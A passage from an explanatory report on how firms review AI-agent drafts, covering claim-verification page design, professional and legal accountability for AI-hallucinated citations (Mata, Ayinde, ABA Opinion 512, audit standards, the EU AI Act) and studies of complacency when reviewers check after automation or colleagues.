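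Most of the explanations that failed showed which inputs had influenced the AI. For example, highlighted words in a film review aren't enough to verify whether the whole review is positive, whereas a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born. A market report contains both kinds of claim. A reviewer can use a cited passage to verify a freight statistic, but not to verify whether a new regulation favours small operators.

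Some claims take more than one passage to verify. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the AI claims that one exit has the shortest route and highlights that route. They expect that the highlighting wouldn't help much, because a person also needs to see the shortest routes to the other two exits. Similarly, a reviewer checking that a company is the market leader needs to see its competitors' revenue as well as its own.

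A check can also expose an error without showing the correct answer. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, a claim may be true even if the cited passage doesn't support it.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another approach is to add a cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. For example, they may have to wait for the AI's explanation or give their own judgement first. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021), such steps reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone.

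The forcing functions helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also reduced reliance on correct advice, and participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Extra doubt about sound claims slows a review, and reviewers have little time two days before delivery.

A firm also can't choose a review tool by asking its reviewers which one they prefer. In the second Microsoft study, participants thought the full log would help them verify answers best, although people using the same log in the first study had missed many errors.

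The simplest version for the market report is to hide the AI judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided whether the passage supports the claim. A reviewer who first sees "supported" may read the passage looking for agreement. The reviewer has to read the passage anyway, so hiding the verdict adds only a few seconds per claim.

### A review page for one claim

Suppose the report says that the country's freight volumes grew by 4% in 2025. The experiments suggest a page like this one, with invented contents:

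| Part of the page | Contents for this claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | Freight volumes grew by 4% in 2025. |
| Exact passage | "Road freight rose by 4.0% in 2025, measured in tonnes." National statistical office, March 2026 edition, page 12, with a link to the saved copy |
| Assumptions | Road freight is representative of all freight. The provisional figure for 2025 won't change much. |
| Searched for and not found | Rail and waterway volumes for 2025 (three searches, two pages opened) |
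| Reviewer's judgement | Supported, partly supported or not supported, with a reason |
| Visible only after the judgement | The AI judge's verdict |

The reviewer can see within a minute that the passage covers only road freight. The assumptions show that the agent generalised from road freight to all freight, and the failed searches show why. The reviewer can then change "freight" to "road freight" or ask the agent to try another source for rail. With only a link to the statistical office, the reviewer would first have to find page 12 and might stop reading at "4.0%", missing that the figure covers only road freight.

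The page leaves out the agent's explanation of why the claim is correct, because explanations made people accept more wrong answers. It also has no green ticks. For reviewers who want to see the agent's steps, a link to the log is enough, and it should open at the relevant step.

When the agent computed a figure itself, the citation points to the row in the results file and the script that produced it, rather than to a passage in a source. The page for the 6.0% annual growth in refrigerated transport would show the value 0.0598 and the revenue for 2020 and 2025. It might also list the assumptions, such as that the agent didn't adjust for inflation and left out companies with missing data. Either of these could change the figure by more than rounding does.

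The list of assumptions is the hardest part to produce. In the Microsoft studies, the researchers wrote it by hand. An agent asked to list its own assumptions may leave out the ones it made implicitly, such as that the family lives outside Washington State, whose residents pay less for the aquarium. A second model that compares the claim, the passage and the log would probably find more of them, but it will still miss some. When the list is empty, the page should therefore show "none identified", and a reviewer shouldn't take this to mean that there are no assumptions.

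The failed searches are easier, because software can copy them from the log. The software should keep "not found" separate from "contradicted", since a source that gives a different figure is a much bigger problem than a search that found nothing. Copying only works if the firm has a log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 research systems publish the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, though some of the others may keep them privately.

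Nobody has tested this exact page, and it could produce false confidence as the Microsoft interface did. If each page takes two minutes, the 17 flagged claims take about half an hour instead of almost three hours, which leaves more time to look for omissions.

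## Who answers for the work under professional rules and law

If the consultancy releases the market report after review with a wrong growth rate, and the client loses money by relying on it, the agent can't pay damages or lose a licence. Existing rules hold the people and firms that used the agent responsible, but they differ on which of them is responsible and how much checking is required. Lawyers have some of the most detailed rules and by far the most public cases.

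### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper filed in a federal civil case. The court must strike an unsigned paper if nobody promptly corrects the omission (text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). By signing, the lawyer certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" (summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*) that the legal arguments have a basis in law and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it.

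So the rule requires a reasonable effort, not a perfect document. A lawyer who read a case but misunderstood it may have a defence, but an inquiry is hard to call reasonable if the lawyer never opened the case. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

Except in exceptional circumstances, the court must hold the signer's firm jointly responsible. It did so in June 2023 in Mata v. Avianca, the first famous case about AI. Two lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge couldn't find them, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, also written by ChatGPT. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, the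 judge punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the fake cases, not merely for the first mistake.

Some courts have since made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the legal authorities exist and are cited accurately. The first requirement is what this report calls citation validity, and the second may well include citation support, depending on how courts read "accurately".

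### The duty to supervise

When a lawyer sends a memo only to a client, the state's version of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct applies, but Rule 11 doesn't. The American Bar Association (ABA) writes the Model Rules as a template, and states make them binding by adopting them, with their own changes.

Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to set up measures that keep the firm's lawyers within the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another has a similar duty for that person's work. Rule 5.3 extends both duties to work done by nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. A supervisor is also responsible for someone else's violation if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

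In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which isn't binding by itself. Under the opinion, managers should have a clear policy on which uses of AI they permit, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and follow the policy. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller subset and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

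This is close to calibrated trust, because the lawyer measures the tool on one kind of task and relies on it for that task. The example leaves open how many contracts to read, what error rate counts as accurate, and when to test again, for example after a model update.

The opinion also allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge the client for time spent instructing the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for hours the tool saved.

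Work from a specialist tool still needs checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those systems are a few generations old, and newer ones probably do better.

### The English ruling in Ayinde

The leading English decision is the High Court's joint ruling in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). *Responsible Legal Augmentation* (Abbasi, 2025) goes through it paragraph by paragraph.

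In the first case, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training) cited five nonexistent authorities on behalf of a homeless man. One of them carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She gave inconsistent accounts of where the citations came from. An earlier judge found that she had included them "not caring whether they existed or not" and ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

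In the second case, a claimant sought £89.4 million from a bank. His witness statement cited 45 authorities. Eighteen of them didn't exist, and many of the others were irrelevant or didn't contain the quoted passages. The claimant had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court called this a "lamentable failure". A consultancy could easily be in the solicitor's position if it copies numbers from a client's AI-generated slides into a report.

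The High Court required lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, but it didn't ban AI. A tax tribunal had suggested several ways to reduce the risk, including telling the tool not to answer if it isn't sure and asking it for weaknesses in the argument. The High Court didn't think those two instructions materially reduced the risk.

The barrister had also compared a wrong citation to a wrong label on a tin that holds the right product. The court rejected the argument because a legal proposition gets its authority from the case behind it. Deloitte's assurance that its errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list resembles the barrister's argument. A freight volume forecast doesn't get its authority from a footnote in quite the same way, but a client who can't trace the forecast has no reason to prefer it to a guess.

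The court listed penalties for lawyers who break these duties, ranging from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. It decided against contempt proceedings for the pupil barrister, partly because she was very junior and "operating outside of her level of competence". It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent such errors.

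### What the count of court cases measures

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who maintains the database, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The count was 1,455 in May. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, as well as some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An accusation by the other side is not enough for inclusion, and the count excludes fake citations that no judge noticed.

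Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. In a LawDistrict analysis reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* provisionally lists 64% of its 100 British entries as involving self-represented people and 18% as involving lawyers. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the shares don't show which group makes more errors. Neither count includes filings that used AI and were fine.

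The types of error are more useful to a firm designing a check. Of the 3,609 errors LawDistrict classified, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresentations of real ones and 20% false quotations. A check that only confirms that each case exists would miss the misrepresentations and most likely many of the false quotations.

Whether the problem is growing depends on the period. Legal Reader calls it accelerating because the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025. But Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools.

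Part of the fall probably comes from a delay in finding cases. The legal-AI site Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so the database grew by 150 in the following six weeks. Only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries concern decisions from before October, assuming that Charlotin dates cases by decision and removed none. The counts for the earlier quarters may still rise.

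### Auditors

Auditing standards come closest to the process that the market report needs. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets them for audits of listed companies. Its standard on supervision, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for the team's work. Under AS 1215, the documentation must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates, and the firm must keep it for seven years.

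The third part is an independent review. Under AS 1220, a reviewer from outside the engagement team evaluates the team's significant judgements, and the firm can't let the client use the audit report until the reviewer approves its release. But the reviewer isn't expected to repeat the whole audit. Someone who reviewed a consulting report this way would probably question the choice of market definition but not check the sources cited in the footnotes.

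International standards have a similar structure. ISA 220 (Revised), on quality management in an audit, lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's professional scepticism.

None of these standards was written for agents, and regulators have mostly made minor changes to them. PCAOB amendments that apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 cover how auditors use software to analyse electronic data. The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025, with a worked example and advice on documenting AI tools. In a review published at the same time, it found that the six largest audit firms didn't formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality, even though a named partner was responsible for each audit.

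These rules didn't apply to Deloitte's work for the Australian government because a review of a welfare IT system isn't an audit. Large accounting firms have procedures for independent review and for keeping long-term records, but nobody requires them to use those procedures in consulting.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

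Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and access to public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

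Neither list covers a report on refrigerated transport or most other client reports. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so an agent isn't high-risk just because a wrong market size can cost a client millions. Even legal research for a law firm is generally not covered, because the entry on justice applies to systems for courts and dispute-resolution bodies.

A consultancy could still fall under these rules without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants for a client, it has given the agent a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the consultancy may then count as the provider, which has many more duties than a deployer.

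Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of the AI system's risk level. A deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if the text has been under human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A report that stays with the client isn't published, so the article doesn't cover it, but it may well cover a report that a ministry puts on its website.

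The article sets no minimum standard for the review, so a firm that skims a draft in ten minutes could still claim the exemption.

### Consultants and their contracts

Anyone can call themselves a management consultant. A consultant who is also a chartered accountant has to follow that profession's ethical code, but most consultants have no licensing body that could discipline them. So the client's protection comes mainly from the contract and the general law on negligence.

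A contract typically describes the deliverable and the standard of care, sets payment dates, and limits how much the firm has to pay if something goes wrong. It may also say that only the client can rely on the report. Paying in instalments gives the client some leverage, though Deloitte refunded only the final instalment to the Australian department.

A disclosure clause requires the firm to tell the client about its use of AI, and it should cover each task separately. Deloitte's client had agreed to AI for the code, but the errors were in the footnotes. Under a clause that covered only whether the firm used AI, the firm could truthfully answer "yes" without saying whether it used AI for the footnotes.

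For the market report, a useful clause would list the tasks given to the agent and require a named person to sign off. It would also set how long the firm keeps the work record, let the client inspect the parts that don't contain other people's confidential data, and require the firm to correct errors at its own expense. Disclosing the use of AI doesn't by itself correct any errors, and a client who has agreed to that use may find it harder to complain.

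Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had already published model clauses on suppliers' use of AI before the errors came to light. In November 2025, a month after the refund became public, the government released a plan for AI in the public service that included setting clearer expectations for outside providers. The plan changes purchasing policy, but it doesn't require consultants to be licensed or create a fixed penalty for citing an invented source.

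### The rules side by side

| | Who is answerable | What they must do | Record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lawyers | The signer and usually the firm; supervisors for their own failures | Make a reasonable inquiry, supervise staff, have a policy on AI | None specific to AI checks | Fines, the other side's costs, professional discipline |
| English lawyers | The lawyer, and the firm or law centre | Check AI research against authoritative sources | None specific to AI checks | Costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt |
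| Auditors of US-listed companies | The engagement partner and the firm | Supervise, document, get independent approval before release | Who did and reviewed what, and when, for seven years | Fines, bans, loss of registration |
| Deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | The organisation using the system | Appoint competent overseers with authority | System logs for at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
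| Deployers whose AI text is published in the EU | The organisation using the system | Disclose, or have the text reviewed with someone responsible for publication | None set by Article 50 | As above |
| Consultants | The firm, under its contract | Whatever the contract and ordinary care require | Whatever the contract requires | Refund, damages up to any cap |

Only the auditors' row requires a record of who reviewed which piece of work.

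### When naming a reviewer shifts the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system easier to justify. Green would require an agency to show that a system is suitable for the task and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

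In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and left a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice flying manually at high altitude.

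Liability works best as an incentive to check work when the person who bears it also controls the budget. The usual argument is that liability makes firms pay for checking by raising the cost of missed errors. A firm that expects to pay for errors can allow more time, buy a better agent or promise a shorter report, but a junior analyst with the same liability and 100 items to check by Thursday can only work longer hours.

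The court cases support Elish less than one might expect. In Mata, the firm and its lawyers shared the fine. In Ayinde, the law centre paid as much as the pupil barrister, and the court also addressed the responsibilities of the people who run chambers and firms.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk used AI to draft an order for a federal judge in Mississippi. The order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislative text, errors the trial court called "clerical". In October 2026, a US appeals court vacated the judge's injunction and reassigned the case to another judge, so the judge faced consequences as well as the clerk.

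These people also had more control than the pilots Elish describes. The lawyers could have checked whether a case existed in a few minutes, at any time before filing. Elish's objection fits better when a reviewer has two days to check a 200-page report and no access to the work record. It also fits errors that people miss even when they look, as participants in the Microsoft studies often did.

There is less evidence that liability changes behaviour. LawDistrict counted just over $1.15 million in recorded sanctions, which averages about $1,000 for each of the 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026, or less if the total includes older cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion. A firm that considered only the fines might decide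 that checking isn't worth the money. Damage to a lawyer's reputation and referral to a regulator probably cost much more, but the average fine doesn't include them.

Lawyers sometimes repeat the mistake even after being caught. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who had to correct a brief with fake cases and filed a new version with more of them. Mata was in the news worldwide in 2023, but the number of such cases kept growing for years afterwards. Many of the later ones involved people without lawyers, who had no firm or licence to lose and may never have heard of Mata. If Charlotin is right that better tools explain most of the recent fall, liability can't explain much of it, although vendors may have improved their tools partly because lawyers were afraid of sanctions.

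Green's criticism is stronger than the reply to it. Several of these rules require a responsible person, but none requires evidence that this person can find the errors. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, even though Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. The ABA's contract example comes closest to what Green wants, since the lawyer has to test the tool before relying on it, but that test doesn't measure the lawyer's ability to find errors.

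Naming someone is still better than naming no one, provided the person has the authority to hold the report back. On the market report, that is the partner, who can ask the client for another week or remove the figures that nobody could trace. If the firm puts a junior analyst's name on the release form instead, it will have a sign-off on file, but an error will be about as likely as if it had named no one.

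## Dividing review among people

The partner who signs the release form for the market report has two days and other clients waiting. That isn't enough time to check 17 flagged citations, trace the 31 computed figures that the software didn't certify, and judge whether the market definition makes sense. So several people share the review, and each has to know which part is theirs. Otherwise the partner may assume that an analyst opened the sources, while the analyst assumes that the partner will read everything closely.

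### Four roles

| Role | Receives | Checks | Attests that | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefer, who instructed the agent | The draft and the agent's assumptions | Whether the draft answers the client's question | The list of tasks given to the agent is complete | The brief, later instructions and any edits made by hand |
| Source checker | Each claim with its passage or results row, plus the saved sources and scripts | Whether the evidence supports the sentence | They compared this sentence with this evidence | A verdict, a reason and the time taken, for each claim |
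| Subject expert | The whole draft, and a list of what the agent excluded or couldn't find | Definitions, methods, plausibility and omissions | The method suits the question and the conclusions follow | Written objections, and what the team did about each |
| Signer | The corrected draft, the source checker's verdicts and the expert's objections | Whether anything is still open or has changed since someone checked it | The firm is ready to release this version | A dated approval of one exact file |

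The source checker needs to read carefully and feel free to write "not supported" without first finding out what is true, but doesn't need to know much about refrigerated transport.

The expert looks for errors that match the record, such as treating companies with similar names as one group. The source checker would rightly pass the resulting market shares, but someone who knows the industry might notice that two companies in the group are competitors.

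The signer approves one exact file because people keep editing after the source check. A consultant who shortens a sentence can change "road freight" back to "freight", and the source checker's verdict then no longer applies to the text.

A small firm can combine roles. With two people, the briefer can also act as subject expert if they know the industry, while the other person checks sources and signs.

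### Why the briefer shouldn't be the only checker

Under30CEO's *AI Guardrails Lag as 62% See Errors Reach Clients*, an article for people who run small companies, recommends that someone other than the person who wrote the prompt review the answer, because the prompt writer already believes it. That reason is too sweeping, since many people distrust the answers they get. But even a sceptical prompt writer has trouble seeing some errors.

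Someone who writes a brief on "the cold chain market" and means only transport will probably read the draft that way, even if the agent also included warehousing. A colleague who hasn't seen the brief has to work out from the text what the market includes, as the client will.

The briefer may also have run the agent several times and kept the draft with the clearest story. Nobody else will know this unless the briefer writes it down, which is why their record includes every later instruction. The briefer is usually also the person who promised the draft by a deadline.

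The person who briefed the agent knows best what the client asked for, and can spot a missing country or a wrong base year in seconds. It makes sense for them to check the draft first, before anyone spends time checking the sources of a chapter the client didn't want.

### A table of claims

Suppose Lind briefed the agent, Dvořák checks sources, Osei is the transport expert and Brady is the partner. A few rows of their table might look like this (people and results invented):

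| Claim in the draft | Checker | Method | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight volumes grew by 4% in 2025 | Dvořák | Read page 12 of the saved bulletin | Partly supported. Changed to "road freight" | 2 |
| Refrigerated transport revenue grew by 6.0% a year | Dvořák | Matched the results row and recalculated | Supported | 6 |
| The same claim | Osei | Read the list of companies the script left out | Acceptable, with a note on missing data | 15 |
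| The largest operator had 31% of the market in 2025 | Dvořák | Compared with the results file | Misattributed: 31% is the 2024 share. Corrected to 28% | 5 |
| The new regulation favours small operators | Osei | Read the regulation and its exemptions | Too strong. Now presented as the firm's opinion | 25 |
| Rail carries almost no refrigerated goods | Dvořák | Couldn't open the source | Not checked. Brady removed the claim | 3 |
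| Diesel prices fell in 2025 | None | Automated checks only | Released unread | 0 |

The growth rate has two rows because the two checkers answered different questions. Dvořák can confirm that 6.0% follows from the agent's data without knowing whether it was reasonable to leave out those companies. If the last row had Dvořák's name on it because he was "responsible for sources", the table would record a check that never happened.

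Brady's signature on the whole report means that the firm stands behind it, with the legal consequences described earlier, but it doesn't show that anyone opened page 12. A signature on a single claim covers much less, so it is harder to give by accident. A checker filling in a row for one of Deloitte's six footnotes to an imaginary book would have needed a copy of the book, which didn't exist.

Claim signatures also have a gap, because they don't cover omissions. A missing paragraph has no row to sign. A report could have 100 accurate claims and never mention that the client's main competitor entered the market last year. So the firm needs both kinds of signature, and the expert's objections have to cover the whole report.

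The time column can expose a check that nobody really made, such as 31 figures passed in ten minutes, but a plausible time doesn't prove that the checker was paying attention.

### Checking after someone else

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Participants uncovered each blurred image piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much they looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm appeared to have already marked the defects, though the researchers had scripted the marks. These marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then left out 5 of the last 24.

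People working alone found 4.23 of those 5 defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it and felt that they were working hard. A log of pages opened and minutes spent would therefore not have revealed the problem. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people who followed the robot looked at the defects without taking them in.

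The result is less solid than its published p-value of 0.029 suggests. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test, so the researchers probably used a one-sided test. That is defensible because they had predicted the direction of the effect, but with 42 people there is still a fair chance that the result is a fluke.

The cause is also uncertain. Cymek and colleagues set out to study social loafing, which means making less effort in a team than alone. But people who followed the robot had also gone through 240 images with no unmarked defects, while people working alone had been finding defects throughout. Searchers tend to miss things that rarely appear, so rarity might explain the difference without any loafing. The consequence for a firm is much the same either way. Better automated checks leave fewer errors for a reviewer to find,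 which makes the next one easier to miss.

A later study with human partners found less of a problem. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which appeared only 36 times in 320 images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were going first or second in a pair.

In one experiment with 60 participants, people working in pairs didn't see their partner's marks. They worked as long and covered as much of each image as people working alone, so knowing that someone else would also check didn't make them careless.

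In the other experiment, with 57 participants, the person going second saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. In the last quarter, the marks stopped and nine letters were left to find. People going second found almost as many of these as people working alone (3.05 against 3.21). Over the whole session, people going second also marked fewer wrong spots than people working alone (0.42 on average against 1.58).

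People who went first took the longest, at 8.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 7.0 for people who went second. They knew their partner would see their marks, which may have made them more careful, although the difference from working alone could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, it supports putting names in the table of claims, which takes little effort and lets Osei and Brady see what Dvořák approved.

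The studies differ in too many ways to tell why people relied on the robot but not, or hardly, on a human partner. Cymek describes earlier experiments that suggest when reliance on a human partner is a concern. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants had three tasks at once, people who could see a reliable partner's verdicts did substantially less checking of their own. In a laboratory study of document checking, the closest of these to reviewing a report, people spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not if the earlier reviewer had been less reliable.

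Two people checking at the same time can catch no more than one person would. In two aviation studies that Cymek cites, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In another study, pairs monitoring an automated plant cross-checked about as many of its decisions in total as one person did alone. Emailing two colleagues to "have a look" at a draft may therefore result in about as much checking as asking one.

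Medicine has long used double checks, but the evidence on them is mixed. Interview studies on double-checking drug doses, also cited by Cymek, suggest that staff may feel less responsible, skip the check under time pressure or defer to a senior colleague. Interviews can't show how often this happens or how many wrong doses get through. Some studies found that two radiologists reading the same mammograms detected slightly more cancers than a single reader, while one study found no difference. In another, false alarms outweighed the gain.

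Deference seems especially likely in a consultancy. If Brady, a partner, has told the team he likes the 31% figure, Dvořák has to contradict him to correct it. The source checker should therefore finish before the partner comments on individual claims.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors and work independently, the second catches 40% of the 60% that the first missed, so together they catch

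$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.64.$$

If the second reviewer leans on the first and finds only 10% of what is left, the total is

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.46.$$

In a draft with 50 errors, two reviews would catch 32 in the better case and 23 in the worse one. A single review would catch 20, so in the worse case the firm pays for a second review to catch three more errors.

The 10% is an assumption, and it is more pessimistic than the result of the circuit-board experiment. There, people who checked after the robot found 22% fewer of the defects it had missed than people who worked alone. If the catch rate of a reviewer who normally finds 40% of errors fell by the same proportion, they would find 31% of the remaining errors, and the pair would catch 59% of the total. The drop may well be larger for a reviewer who has other work to do.

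Treating the reviewers as independent is also an assumption, even if they never speak, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the value used earlier for AI reviewers, two people who each catch 40% of errors would together catch about 54%.

In Cymek's experiment with hidden marks, people working alone found 39.8% of the letters, so by the formula two of them should find 63.7%. The pairs actually found 70.9%. (Cymek gives the expected figure as 64.9%, which doesn't quite follow from the published averages.)

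This probably doesn't mean that pairs beat independent reviewers. The people in pairs also happened to find more letters individually, 50% for those going first and 46% for those going second. Two independent inspectors with those rates would together find about 73%, slightly more than the pairs did. The pairs also marked nearly twice as many wrong spots as people working alone, 3.0 compared with 1.6.

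Finding an E in visual noise takes no expertise, so the inspectors had little reason to miss the same letters. But two consultants with the same training might both accept a bad market definition. For most of the report, a second person therefore adds most by doing a different job from the first, as a second AI reviewer does. When the firm wants two people to check the same claim, such as a figure that the client's decision depends on, the second should give a verdict before seeing the first person's. If they disagree, Osei or Brady can settle it.

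### When nobody explains the duty

When checking citations is vaguely part of everyone's job, as in academic peer review, reviewers can be left with little guidance on how to do it. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences on AI and human–computer interaction. Most of the guidelines asked reviewers to judge how a paper relates to earlier work. Only one, ICLR's, encouraged them to look up citations, and none explained how to decide whether a citation supports its claim.

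The researchers then interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203. Of the 188 who consult reviewer guidelines, 95 said the guidelines didn't explicitly mention checking citations, 79 had seen only a brief mention and 14 had seen detailed instructions.

Left to themselves, the interviewed reviewers checked a few citations that seemed important or interesting. One saw checking the literature as "primarily the author's responsibility". That is true, but a partner might use the same reasoning to leave the checking to the analyst. In the survey, 88% named lack of time as an obstacle and 63% had trouble finding the exact statement in the source.

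In a survey, reviewers who were more aware of guidelines reported checking more citations. Conscientious reviewers may also read more guidelines, so this doesn't prove that better guidelines would help. Fewer than 5% of those invited completed the survey, and they may care more about citations than those who didn't.

The same paper gives an example of an error that review can miss. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients, which is clear from reading it.

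Conference reviewers are mostly volunteers, whereas a consultancy can tell its staff what to do. Its instructions need to be more specific than "Please review the draft", however. For example, it could ask Dvořák to open the passage for each assigned claim, compare the subject, place, period and unit with those in the sentence, and write "partly supported" if the passage covers less than the sentence does.

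### How many firms do this?

Macabacus sells software for preparing and checking financial models and presentations. Its press release *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents use AI at least weekly for such work, but only 23% have all four of the guardrails the company asked about: approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and review workflows.

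Under30CEO describes the last of these as "a named reviewer", which is more specific than the press release, since a workflow could be a shared inbox. The 23% also leaves out any firm that has a named reviewer and checks its facts but not its logos and fonts. So the survey doesn't establish how many firms combine a named reviewer with a factual check. It does suggest that many firms have very little in place, since Randall (2026) reports in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* that 36% of people who use AI daily or weekly work at firms with no guardrails.

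The headline figure of 62% needs even more caution. It is the share of respondents who believe an AI-generated error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Some of those errors may never have left the firm, and nobody audited the documents. The release gives 46% for people who think an error "probably" got through unnoticed, which is closer to a suspicion than a report of an error.

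Macabacus surveyed its own users and doesn't state in the release how many of the 75,000 answered. On the same day, it launched an AI tool for reviewing presentations, and in that announcement Macabacus (2026) turned the belief into "as many as 62%" of teams "reporting they have shipped an AI-generated error".

In the survey, 43% of analysts and associates said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Randall notes that junior staff often produce the AI-assisted drafts and senior staff review them. The difference in confidence fits the case against letting briefers check alone, and it is less convenient for selling software than the other findings. The survey can't show which group is right about the quality.

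### What a reviewer needs

The people named in the table need the skills their roles require. Osei has to know how the transport industry works, and Dvořák has to be able to read a statistical table and the language it is in. If a firm gives the regulation claim to Dvořák because Osei is on holiday, it can't rely much on the verdict.

Reviewers also need enough time to check the claims assigned to them, and the firm should set that time aside before it promises a delivery date. They need access to the work record too. Without the results file, Dvořák could confirm that the 31% looked plausible but not that it belonged to 2024. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed.

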